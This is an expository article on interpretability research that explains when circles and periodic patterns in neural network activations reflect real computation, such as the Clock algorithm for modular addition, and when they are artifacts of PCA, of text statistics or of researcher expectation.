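# Spurious circles and periodic artifacts in the analysis of neural network activations

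## Why do researchers look for circles in language models?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word, or numeral. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the vectors it produces while processing an input are its activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's activations and weights what procedure it follows, and they repeatedly find circular patterns. When they plot a model's vectors for the twelve months, the months fall in calendar order around a ring. The vectors for numbers rise and fall with regular periods, and a periodic pattern can also be plotted as a ring.

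Small networks trained to add numbers around a clock face also contain rings, and in some cases researchers have shown in detail that the network uses them to add. A ring in a large model is therefore a possible clue to how the model calculates. Some rings do reflect the calculation, but others come from the plotting method, regularities in the training text, or the expectations of the person searching. Telling these cases apart takes some mathematics.

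### Embeddings and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer begins with a table that holds one vector per token, the token embedding. If $t$ is a vector with a 1 in the token's slot and 0 everywhere else, the embedding is $W_E t$, so multiplying by the matrix $W_E$ just picks out a column. With three tokens and two-dimensional vectors, take

$$W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

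The third token then has the embedding (1, 1), whatever text surrounds it, so "March" the month and "March" the order to soldiers start with the same embedding.

Context comes in through the layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as the embedding $h_0$ plus everything added since:

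$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right).$$

If the embedding is (1, 1), attention adds (0, 2) and the MLP adds (−1, 0), the stream after one layer is (0, 3).

The picture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. They noted that layers read the stream through linear projections, so a layer can pick up some directions and ignore others, and that whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until another layer deletes it. A vector can therefore carry information that nothing downstream reads. They also observed that the stream's coordinate axes have no special meaning, because rotating the space along with all the matrices that touch it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Plotting the first two coordinates of a month's vector is therefore pointless, and a researcher has to choose directions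 by some other rule.

### Principal components and Fourier spectra

The usual rule is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Stack the vectors as rows of a matrix, subtract their mean from each row, and factor the result $X$ by singular value decomposition, here in the notation of Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*:

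$$X = \Phi \Lambda^{1/2} U^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ are the principal directions, in order of the variance along them, and the rows of $XU = \Phi\Lambda^{1/2}$ are the new coordinates of the items. For example, the four vectors (5, 1, 0), (5, 0, 1), (5, −1, 0) and (5, 0, −1) have mean (5, 0, 0). Subtracting the mean makes every first coordinate zero and leaves equal variation in the other two, so PCA keeps the plane of those two, and the plot shows four points evenly spaced around a circle. This plot keeps all the variation, but real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a flat plot of them can leave out much of their variation.

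For numbers, which come in a natural order, researchers also use the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves. Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number $n$, for $n = 0$ to $N-1$. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, compute

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n} \big[\cos(2\pi\nu n) - i\,\sin(2\pi\nu n)\big]\, e(n), \qquad \nu = 0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N},$$

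(where $i$ is the square root of −1) and take the squared length of $F_\nu$ as the power at frequency $\nu$, or period $1/\nu$. A Fourier spike is a peak in power at one frequency relative to the neighboring frequencies.

Suppose four numbers have the one-dimensional embeddings 1, −1, 1, −1. At $\nu = 1/2$ every term of the sum equals 1, so $F_{1/2} = 4/2 = 2$ and the power is 4. The terms cancel at every other frequency, so all the power is at period 2. This is because the embedding depends only on whether a number is even or odd. If the same four values are instead in the order 1, 1, −1, −1, all the power moves from period 2 to $\nu = 1/4$ and its mirror image $3/4$. The spectrum therefore depends on the order in which the researcher arranges the tokens, as well as on the vectors.

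When activations follow the cosine of a number along one direction and the sine along another, with the same period, the pair is a Fourier feature. The numbers lie on a circle when the two directions are plotted against each other.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus $P$. On a clock, where $P = 12$, ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with $P = 113$, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized those pairs but failed on the rest for a long time. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted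 to find out what procedure the network had learned.

It works with angles. Write $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, where the whole number $k$ counts how often the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The embedding turns an input $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point at angle $w_k a$, and does the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers then multiply and combine these values. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two angles, they follow the school identities

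$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and so arrive at the point for the sum. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. The network does this at five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

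Take 60 + 80. The sum is 140, and the remainder on division by 113 is 27. At $k = 14$, each step of one turns the circle by 14 × 360/113, about 44.6 degrees. With whole turns removed, 60 lies at 156.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1. The angles add to 484.2, which is 124.2 after a full turn comes off, and 27 lies at 124.2 degrees. So far so good, but 35 lies at 121.1 degrees, hardly any distance away. On this circle alone, the wrong answer 35 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The other frequencies separate them:

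| Frequency $k$ | Score of 27 | Score of 28 | Score of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The five waves all peak together at 27 and partly cancel elsewhere. This is constructive interference, and it is why a handful of circles can do what one circle does badly. (The table gives the frequencies equal weight. The trained network weights them somewhat unequally.)

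Researchers now call this procedure the Clock algorithm, to distinguish it from the Pizza algorithm, another method small networks use to add with circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later gave a more exact account, based on two-layer networks without attention. Each neuron in these networks settles on a single frequency and gives only a noisy signal by itself. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread almost evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel when the output layer adds their signals. The paper compares this to a majority vote.

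### What made the case convincing

Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding matrix had non-negligible weight at only six frequencies. They rightly treated this as suggestive evidence, since only five of the six seem to play a significant part later in the network. Even in a one-layer toy model, then, a clear peak in the embedding's spectrum could contribute little to later computation.

The matrix that leads from the MLP neurons to the outputs reduces almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Projecting the neurons' activity onto those ten directions gave the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, with 93 to 98% of the variance explained. This is a much stronger finding than a circle of inputs, because it shows the angle of the *sum* in the directions that the output weights use. Of the 512 neurons,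 433 also followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then used ablation, which means overwriting part of a network's activations, with zeros or with their average over a dataset, and seeing how the output changes. They did this in Fourier space, writing the outputs for all input pairs as a sum of waves and setting chosen waves to zero. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss (the measure of error) significantly, but deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.

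That experiment edits the network's output, so it shows what the answers consist of but not how the network computes them. A companion experiment edited the MLP's activity, earlier in the network, and showed that performance depends almost entirely on the ten directions there. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Deleting them and keeping the rest raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the roughly 4.73 that would result from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

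Few results in interpretability are this complete, and the simple setting helped. The network had one layer and one task, and the researchers could run it on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model.

### The search moves to language models

The toy model gave researchers something definite to look for. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Other pretrained models had similar spikes. These periods could help with ordinary addition, even though it has no wraparound, because a number's remainder on division by 10 is its last digit. (Period 2.5 is a harmonic of 10 because four such waves fit into ten numbers.) *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*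 (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The idea for its test questions, such as which day comes two days after Monday, came from the earlier work on modular arithmetic.

The analogy is attractive, but because the toy model had both the circle and the computation, a researcher who finds the circle in a larger model may assume, without checking, that the computation is there too.

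### Present, readable, used

Researchers who report a circle may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the shape is *present*, meaning that the months lie near a circle in order in some plane, or that the spectrum of the number embeddings has a spike. A stronger claim is that the information is *readable*, meaning that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) can recover the month or the remainder for items outside its training set. The strongest is that the network *uses* the structure, so that its answers depend on the circle in the way the proposed algorithm predicts. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on the concept of representation in philosophy and several sciences, draws a similar distinction between states that merely carry information, states that a system could use, and states that it does use.

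None of these claims guarantees the next. Fu and colleagues trained a network whose number embeddings have strong spikes at period 10, yet a linear probe predicts the remainder no better than chance. The residual stream also has plenty of room for information that is readable but unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents a case in vision transformers that count objects in images. At the final layer, probes accurately read the count from activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. At middle layers, swapping the activations flipped the answer even though probes could recover little of the count, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

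To test whether a model uses a circle, researchers have to change its activations and observe the output. Besides ablation, the standard tool is activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activation with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of saving activations from "The Louvre is in", inserting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking how far the model's answer shifts from Rome toward Paris. For a weekday circle, a researcher would replace Monday's position with Thursday's. If the model counts days by moving around the circle, its answer should shift three days later.

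Even a successful patch may not show which algorithm the model uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since an intervention can show that a component matters without establishing what it does. The model might use a month circle to do the addition, or the circle might only represent the month named in the question while the addition happens elsewhere. The second possibility is plausible. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, which has a circle of months, works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February.

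### Three ways to be misled

A PCA projection can produce a loop even when the items don't form a cycle. Historical years run in a line, but Karkada and colleagues showed that the word vectors for these years, projected onto any two principal components, trace Lissajous curves, the looping figures that result when both coordinates are sinusoids. A loop in a PCA plot may therefore mean only that the items have an order.

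The statistics of text can produce a real pattern in a model's vectors, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that the model does arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues derived the ring of months from how often month names occur near one another. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in a training corpus, without using a model, and the counts had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

The effect of expectation is harder to identify because it influences choices that each look reasonable. A researcher who expects a circle chooses which tokens to include, how to order them, which pair of components to plot and which period to test. Hu and colleagues warn that such measurement choices shape what a study finds, and they recommend treating the object one looks for as a hypothesis. The risk is clearest with a circular probe, a linear map trained to send each month to an assigned point on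 a circle, because the circle is built into the training target before any activations are used.

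## Why does principal component analysis draw arcs and loops from ordered data?

It is hard to tell how much of the looping in the curves of historical years comes from history and how much from the method, since wars and decades also affect how people write about dates. A random walk is a cleaner case because it has no underlying pattern to find. A point starts somewhere and repeatedly steps in a random direction from its current position, so the positions have an order only because each lies near the one before.

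### PCA of a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does with a high-dimensional random walk. They were interested because researchers often visualize how a neural network learns by recording all its weights at every training step, running PCA on the record, and plotting the path in the first two components.

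Let $x_t$ be the position after $t$ steps and $\xi_t$ the $t$-th step, so that $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$. If the rows of $X$ are the $n$ positions and the rows of $R$ are the steps, then $SX = R$, where $S$ has 1s on the diagonal and −1s just below it. Therefore $X = S^{-1}R$.

The coordinates in a PCA plot come from the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$, the table of inner products between positions, after subtracting the mean. (A matrix only stretches its eigenvectors, each by a factor called the eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue gives the variance along a component.) Substituting for $X$,

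$$XX^\top = S^{-1}\, RR^\top\, S^{-\top}.$$

In a space with many more dimensions than there are steps, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another, and after scaling they all have length close to 1. This makes $RR^\top$ nearly the identity matrix, so the table of inner products is approximately $(S^\top S)^{-1}$. Nothing in that matrix is random, so with enough dimensions, every random walk has practically the same table.

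A matrix and its inverse share their eigenvectors, so $S^\top S$ will do. It has 2s on the diagonal and −1s on either side, except for a 1 in the last corner. Subtracting the mean has the effect of putting a 1 in the first corner too. For four positions, the result is the matrix on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

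The matrix on the right is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. The two matrices differ only in their corners, which matter less as the walk gets longer. Circulant matrices have waves as eigenvectors (the Fourier modes), because shifting a wave by one place gives another wave of the same frequency. For example, the right-hand matrix doubles both (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein conclude that the eigenvectors for a long walk are also waves.

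The corners still decide which waves fit. On a ring, a wave has to complete whole turns to meet itself. On an open path it has to level off at each end, and half a wave can do that. Component $k$ of the walk therefore follows

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{with variance proportional to} \quad \frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ holds a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the total variance. The first component holds about 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. A researcher who didn't know this might well take the 76% in the first two components as a sign of simple structure.

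Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the result by simulating a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The first five components were cosines of rising frequency, generally within a plotted line's width of the predicted curves. Each component's share of the variance also matched the prediction, except for the highest-numbered components, where a finite walk departs from the limiting formula. The steps needn't come from any particular distribution, as long as they average to zero and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. With 1,000 steps in only 1,000 dimensions, and with noise stronger in some directions than others, the curves were rougher but still recognizable. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, many more than the number of steps in a sequence of twelve months or a few hundred years.

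Pythagoras's theorem gives a more intuitive reason for the bend. If each step has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, the point is $\sqrt{m}$ from its start after $m$ steps. Four times as many steps therefore take it only twice as far, whereas on a straight line they would take it four times as far. The path keeps turning into new dimensions, which appears as a curve in a two-dimensional plot.

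### Arc or circle

Plot the first component of the walk against the second, and write $\theta = \pi t/n$, which runs from 0 to 180 degrees. The coordinates are $x = \cos\theta$ and $y = \cos 2\theta$ once both are rescaled to run between −1 and 1. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, every point lies on

$$y = 2x^2 - 1,$$

a parabola with the first and last positions at its two tips. (PCA fixes the sign of a component arbitrarily, so the arch may come out upside down.) Plotting components 1 and 3 gives $y = 4x^3 - 3x$, which bends twice. These are the simplest Lissajous curves.

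A circle requires two components with the *same* frequency and similar variance, a quarter of a cycle out of phase. If one has much more variance than the other, the circle flattens into an ellipse. An ordinary random walk doesn't produce such a pair, because each of its components has a different frequency and the first has four times the variance of the second.

A walk that returns to its starting point can produce a circle. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein remark in a footnote that the exactly circulant matrix describes such a walk. The matrix's waves come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, like the two in the four-position example. Plotting those two against each other puts the four positions at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle.

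The difference shows up clearly with twelve points. Suppose the months were successive positions of a high-dimensional random walk that either stops at December or leads back from December to January. The formulas above give these values:

| | Open walk | Closed walk |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in component 1 | 62% | 31% |
| Variance in component 2 | 16% | 31% |
| Variance in component 3 | 7% | 8% |
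| Variance in component 4 | 4% | 8% |
| December–January gap in the plot, relative to the largest other step | 6.2 | 1 |

The rings of months in language models close, with December beside January, so the open arch can't explain them. But the closed random walk in the right-hand column also produces a circle, though it has no calendar in it and computes nothing, so a ring alone is weak evidence of calendar arithmetic. Similarity only has to wrap around from the last item to the first, and word co-occurrence could produce that pattern for the months without any arithmetic.

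### Shifted copies of one bump

Besides order among the items, spurious waves can also come from coordinates that all respond in the same way but at slightly different places. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) analyzed pooled recordings of 832 neurons from monkeys that judged which of two fingertip vibrations was faster. The components related to the monkey's decision included one main signal and two more that looked like its first and second derivatives over time. They concluded that the extra two were probably artifacts, because the neurons came from different sessions and their responses didn't line up exactly.

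Suppose every neuron follows the same bump-shaped signal $z(t)$, with neuron $i$ scaled by $a_i$ and shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives its response as

$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i\tau_i\, z'(t).$$

Each neuron's activity is now a mixture of two signals, the bump and its derivative. If the lists $a_i$ and $a_i\tau_i$ are perpendicular, as Kobak and colleagues assume for simplicity, PCA returns those two signals as its components.

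A bump and its derivative form a closed loop when plotted against each other. For the bump $z = e^{-t^2/2}$, the point $(z, z')$ starts near (0, 0), reaches (0.61, 0.61) at $t=-1$, (1, 0) at the peak and (0.61, −0.61) at $t=1$, then returns toward (0, 0). The loop looks like a system going through a cycle, although each neuron's activity rose and fell only once.

A researcher can recognize this loop by checking the variances. When the shifts are typically a fifth of the bump's width, the derivative has only about 2% as much variance as the bump, so the loop appears as a sliver on a plot with equal scales. Plotting software that stretches each axis to fill the frame makes the loop look round.

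Larger shifts remove even that clue. In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of one random staircase-shaped signal and shifted each by a random amount, wrapping around at the ends. PCA of the copies gives sine and cosine waves, which look nothing like the staircase. Shifting by every possible amount treats all positions alike, so the covariance matrix is circulant and its waves come in sine and cosine pairs with equal variance. Plotting the copies against such a pair gives a full circle.

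Shinn (2023), writing in *PNAS*, named these patterns phantom oscillations, meaning waves among the principal components of data that don't oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023), in a commentary on the paper titled *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that smoothness over time or space can be enough to produce them, as can shifts between brief signals. Smooth data vary mostly at low frequencies, so the directions of greatest variance, which PCA finds, are slow waves. Researchers saw the same effect in the early 1990s, when PCA of patches from photographs gave Fourier components. Very different data can therefore share the same components, which Dyer and Kording illustrate with three sets of points, one of them a line drawing of a dinosaur, that have identical PCA axes.

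The same algebra applies to any data of this form, not just brain recordings. If many directions in a language model each respond most strongly to a different year, their responses are also shifted bumps, with years in place of time.

### Horseshoes in roll-call votes

Statisticians have known about the bent arc for much longer and call it the horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, trace it to work done in 1970 on ordering archaeological finds. Ecologists see it when the mix of species changes gradually with altitude or distance from water, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect.

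Diaconis and colleagues studied votes in the United States House of Representatives in 2005. They kept the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of the roll calls and measured the distance between two members by how often they disagreed over 669 votes. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances between items, and compressed the large distances because they trusted the small ones more. This produced two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA applied directly to the votes gave a similar picture.

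Their explanation is a hidden left–right order. In their model, each member sits at a point between 0 and 1, and each bill has a cut-point on the same line. Members on one side of the cut-point vote yes, and those on the other side vote no. Two members disagree on a bill exactly when its cut-point falls between them, so if cut-points are spread evenly, the chance of disagreement equals the distance between the members.

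For PCA, this model is equivalent to the random walk. If we code a yes as ½ and a no as −½, each disagreement adds 1 to the squared distance between two voting records. The squared distance therefore grows in proportion to how far apart the members stand, just as it does for positions on a random walk. Because PCA depends only on those distances, a House with one-dimensional politics would produce the same cosines, the same arch and, for evenly spaced members, the same shares of variance (61% and 15%).

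The order of the members along the horseshoe is correct, but the second axis does not represent a second trait, because members in the model differ only in how far left or right they are. Moderates are at one end of that axis and both extremes are at the other, so a reader could mistake it for "extremism" or "independence" and start looking for its causes.

### When an open arc nearly closes

An arc is easy to tell from a circle, as in the table for the months, when a walk has long memory, meaning that every position remains related to all earlier ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks with a pull toward the origin, which gradually weakens the relation between the point's current position and its earlier ones. Over 1,000 steps, a very weak pull made no visible difference to the curves. They began to deform once the memory was about as long as the walk, and they were unrecognizable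 when it lasted only about ten steps.

The cases in between are easy to misread. Suppose the similarity between items falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) for every tenth of the sequence that separates them. The first component then peaks before reaching the ends of the sequence and drops back to 47% of its maximum at the first and last items, so the tips of the arch curl inward. The first two components hold similar shares of the variance, about 19% and 15%. The plot is a horseshoe about as tall as it is wide, with an opening half its width, and most people would call it a circle if it had only a dozen noisy points.

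So neither roundness nor balanced variances can establish that the items form a cycle. A better check is to measure distances between the full vectors instead of in the plot. If the items form a cycle, the last should be about as close to the first as neighbors usually are to each other. In the horseshoe just described, the first and last items are nearly unrelated in the full space, however close they look in the plot. For twelve positions on an ordinary random walk, the distance between the first and last is $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, times the length of a single step.

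Plotting each component against position in the sequence also helps. In a circle, the first two components have the same frequency, and one lags the other by a quarter of a cycle. In an open arc, the first component changes sign once and the second changes sign twice. These checks take a minute, but they only distinguish an open order from a closed one. Researchers need null models to estimate how often an analysis would produce a convincing ring from unstructured data.

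### Real circles in the wrong pairs

A PCA plot can also look like a tangle when the activations do contain circles. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine. PCA sorts directions by variance and does not match each cosine with its sine. If the first component is the cosine at frequency 14 and the second is the cosine at frequency 35, a plot of the two is a dense Lissajous curve, even though the numbers lie on a perfect circle at each frequency. If two circles have exactly equal variance, every rotation of their four directions explains the variance equally well, so a component can be a blend of both frequencies.

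Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, dealt with this using a method they call circle isolation. They trained networks to add modulo 59, then kept only one pair of the embedding's principal components at a time (1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6). In a network that used the Pizza algorithm, these pairs gave circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The network still answered 32.8% of problems correctly with a single circle, and 91.4% with all three. The method relies on the two components of each circle being adjacent in the PCA ordering, as they were here.

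Zhong and colleagues also list networks whose embeddings aren't circular, including some with "Lissajous-like curves". Such an embedding may contain two complete circles, with the plot showing only one component of each, or it may contain a single wave at each frequency and no circles. To tell which, a researcher can take the Fourier transform of every component over the numbers 0 to 58 and look for pairs with the same frequency. Projecting the embedding directly onto the sine and cosine of each frequency, as Nanda and colleagues did, avoids the need to match components.

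Networks trained on modular addition can also produce the arch seen in a random walk. The Pizza algorithm averages two points on a circle, and when the points are opposite each other, their average falls at the center and no longer indicates the answer. Zhong and colleagues found that the networks had also formed a second set of circles that wind twice as fast, on which those opposite points lie close together. These faster circles contribute little by the end of training and reach only 16.7% accuracy on their own, but they remain visible in the embedding. Plotting a cosine from a slow circle against the matching cosine from its faster counterpart gives $y = 2x^2-1$ again.

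You can tell the two arches apart by the order of the numbers along them. In a random walk, consecutive positions are neighbors on the curve. At frequency 17, adding one moves a number 104 degrees around the circle, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 jump back and forth along the arch. Smoothness can't cause that, because the slowest waves it produces have the most variance and faster ones have less. For the same reason, a strong spike at period 10 in the embeddings of several hundred consecutive numbers isn't the random-walk artifact. It might instead come from how often different numbers appear in text.

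### Turning points in training runs

PCA can produce an arch from any data that accumulates changes, such as the residual stream, where each layer adds its output to a running sum. If every layer of a deep model added an unrelated random vector of similar length, one principal component of the stream would rise steadily across the layers and another would rise and then fall. A researcher could easily mistake the second for a process that peaks in the middle layers.

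Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, during 150,000 steps of training. The path of the weights in the leading components looked almost the same as a random walk's, except that it had extra variance along the first component. The path's shape was therefore poor evidence that the network was learning, although it certainly was.

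The effect has also misled people who study modular addition. Two researchers used a sampler that moves at random among weight settings near a trained network's solution. All their large-scale measurements indicated that it was moving without bias, but its path in the top two components was a smooth curve, so they concluded that it must be drifting in some hidden direction. One of them later ran PCA on a plain random walk and got similar curves.

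However, processes that change in bursts, with quiet periods between them, produce distorted versions of the cosines, and the position of a turn in the curve can then carry information about when the change took place. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, had to decide whether such a turn was meaningful. They trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the input, and varied how many rules each model saw in training. A model can solve the task with a general method that works for any rule (ridge regression), or it can memorize the rules in its training set.

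On a joint PCA plot of all the training runs, models trained on a moderate number of rules first moved toward the general method and then turned toward memorization. Carroll and colleagues note in an appendix that a random walk would also turn. They accepted the turn as real because each model's error on rules from outside its training set fell and then rose again, and was lowest when the second component turned. This error is computed without PCA, so the PCA artifact can't explain why it fell and rose.

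Their comparison of many models also helps, because accumulation alone would not explain why the paths divided as they did. Models trained on only a few rules went straight to memorization, while those trained on very many went straight to the general method and stayed there. But the plots changed noticeably depending on which training steps were included, and the first two components captured only 27.5% of the variance, so the fine detail of the curves is less trustworthy than the error measurements.

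### Spirals in a network that learned nuclear physics

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) presents a harder case. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy (the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart), from the numbers of protons and neutrons. In the first three principal components, the embeddings of those numbers formed a spiral in numerical order. The researchers knew about phantom oscillations and gave two reasons to think the spiral was something else.

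Their first reason was that the predictions stayed nearly as accurate when they projected the activations onto a few leading components and set the rest to zero. This shows that the leading directions carry the information the network uses, but not that the spiral matters, because smooth ordered data also have most of their variance in the first few components. A network that used only a rough estimate of each number's size would pass the same test, even if the spiral in its embeddings were spurious.

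The second reason was that the components had richer structure than noise would give, including a clean split between even and odd numbers. The split is strong evidence of something real, but it doesn't show that the spiral is real, because the two are different features. Smoothness can't explain the split, since it puts neighboring numbers close together and can't pull 50 away from both 49 and 51. Physics offers a good reason for it, which is that protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

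The spiral looks worryingly like an artifact. The first three components of a random walk complete half a wave, one wave and one and a half waves. Viewed along the first axis, the curve makes a single loop with two loose ends, much like one turn of a spiral. In a genuine spiral, the two components that circle the axis would have the same frequency, and several turns would make the difference clear. Kitouni and colleagues seem to have had only about one turn. They fitted a spiral to part of the data (40 to 120 neutrons and 25 to 80 protons), and when they doubled its frequency, they described the ring as going around twice.

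Their other experiments give better evidence that order and smoothness aren't enough to produce the spiral. It appeared only when the network had to predict binding energy, although the numbers fell partly into order for many of the targets. When they trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the embeddings still formed a continuous curve, but no spiral. That network predicted about as well as the one with a spiral, so the task doesn't require it.

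Kitouni and colleagues also changed the fitted spiral and fed the altered embeddings back through the network. Stretching the spiral by 20% along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a roughly constant amount per particle. Increasing its radius sharpened the curve of predicted energy, and doubling its frequency made that curve repeat. The predictions clearly depend, in a fairly orderly way, on where the numbers sit in these three dimensions, which a PCA plot alone could not establish. However, the researchers fitted the spiral to the most spiral-looking stretch of the data, and they acknowledge that they don't yet fully understand how the embeddings lead to the output.

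## Can word co-occurrence alone put the months in a circle?

The rings of months are in the vectors themselves and are not an artifact of PCA. Karkada and colleagues compared the months' full vectors, both in word embeddings built from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. In both, the similarities wrap around from December to January, as a closed ring requires.

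### From word counts to vectors

Word2vec, a method from 2013, is a good test case because it is too simple to do arithmetic on the months. It gives each word a single vector. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushes unrelated ones apart. The model has no layers, a word's vector is the same in every context, and training never involves working out which month comes two months after November.

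Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear within the same short stretch of text, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. If words were scattered independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from independence with

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

Two words score 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, 2/3 if twice that often, and −2/3 if half that often.

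Training a model like word2vec comes close to finding vectors whose inner products match this table as well as possible. The best match uses the table's leading eigenvectors. If $\phi_\mu$ is the eigenvector with the $\mu$-th largest eigenvalue $\lambda_\mu$, then the $\mu$-th coordinate of word $i$ is

$$W_{i\mu} = \sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_\mu(i).$$

When the vectors have enough dimensions, the inner products between months reproduce the table's 12 × 12 block for the months, and PCA on the months finds the eigenvectors of that block. The table of word counts therefore determines the shape the months make. This assumes positive eigenvalues. The real table has about as many negative ones, which complicates the predicted sizes but not the shapes.

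### Why the months get a sine and a cosine

The months have translation symmetry if how often two of them occur together depends only on the interval between them. January and February would then score the same as November and December. We write $C(d)$ for the score of two months $d$ apart. With this symmetry, the months' block of the table is circulant, like the matrix of the closed random walk, so its eigenvectors are waves.

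A few lines of algebra give the eigenvalues. Number the months $j = 0$ to 11 and multiply the block by a cosine that completes $n$ waves a year. Entry $j$ of the result is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi n(j+d)}{12} = \cos\frac{2\pi nj}{12}\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi nd}{12} \;-\; \sin\frac{2\pi nj}{12}\sum_d C(d)\sin\frac{2\pi nd}{12}.$$

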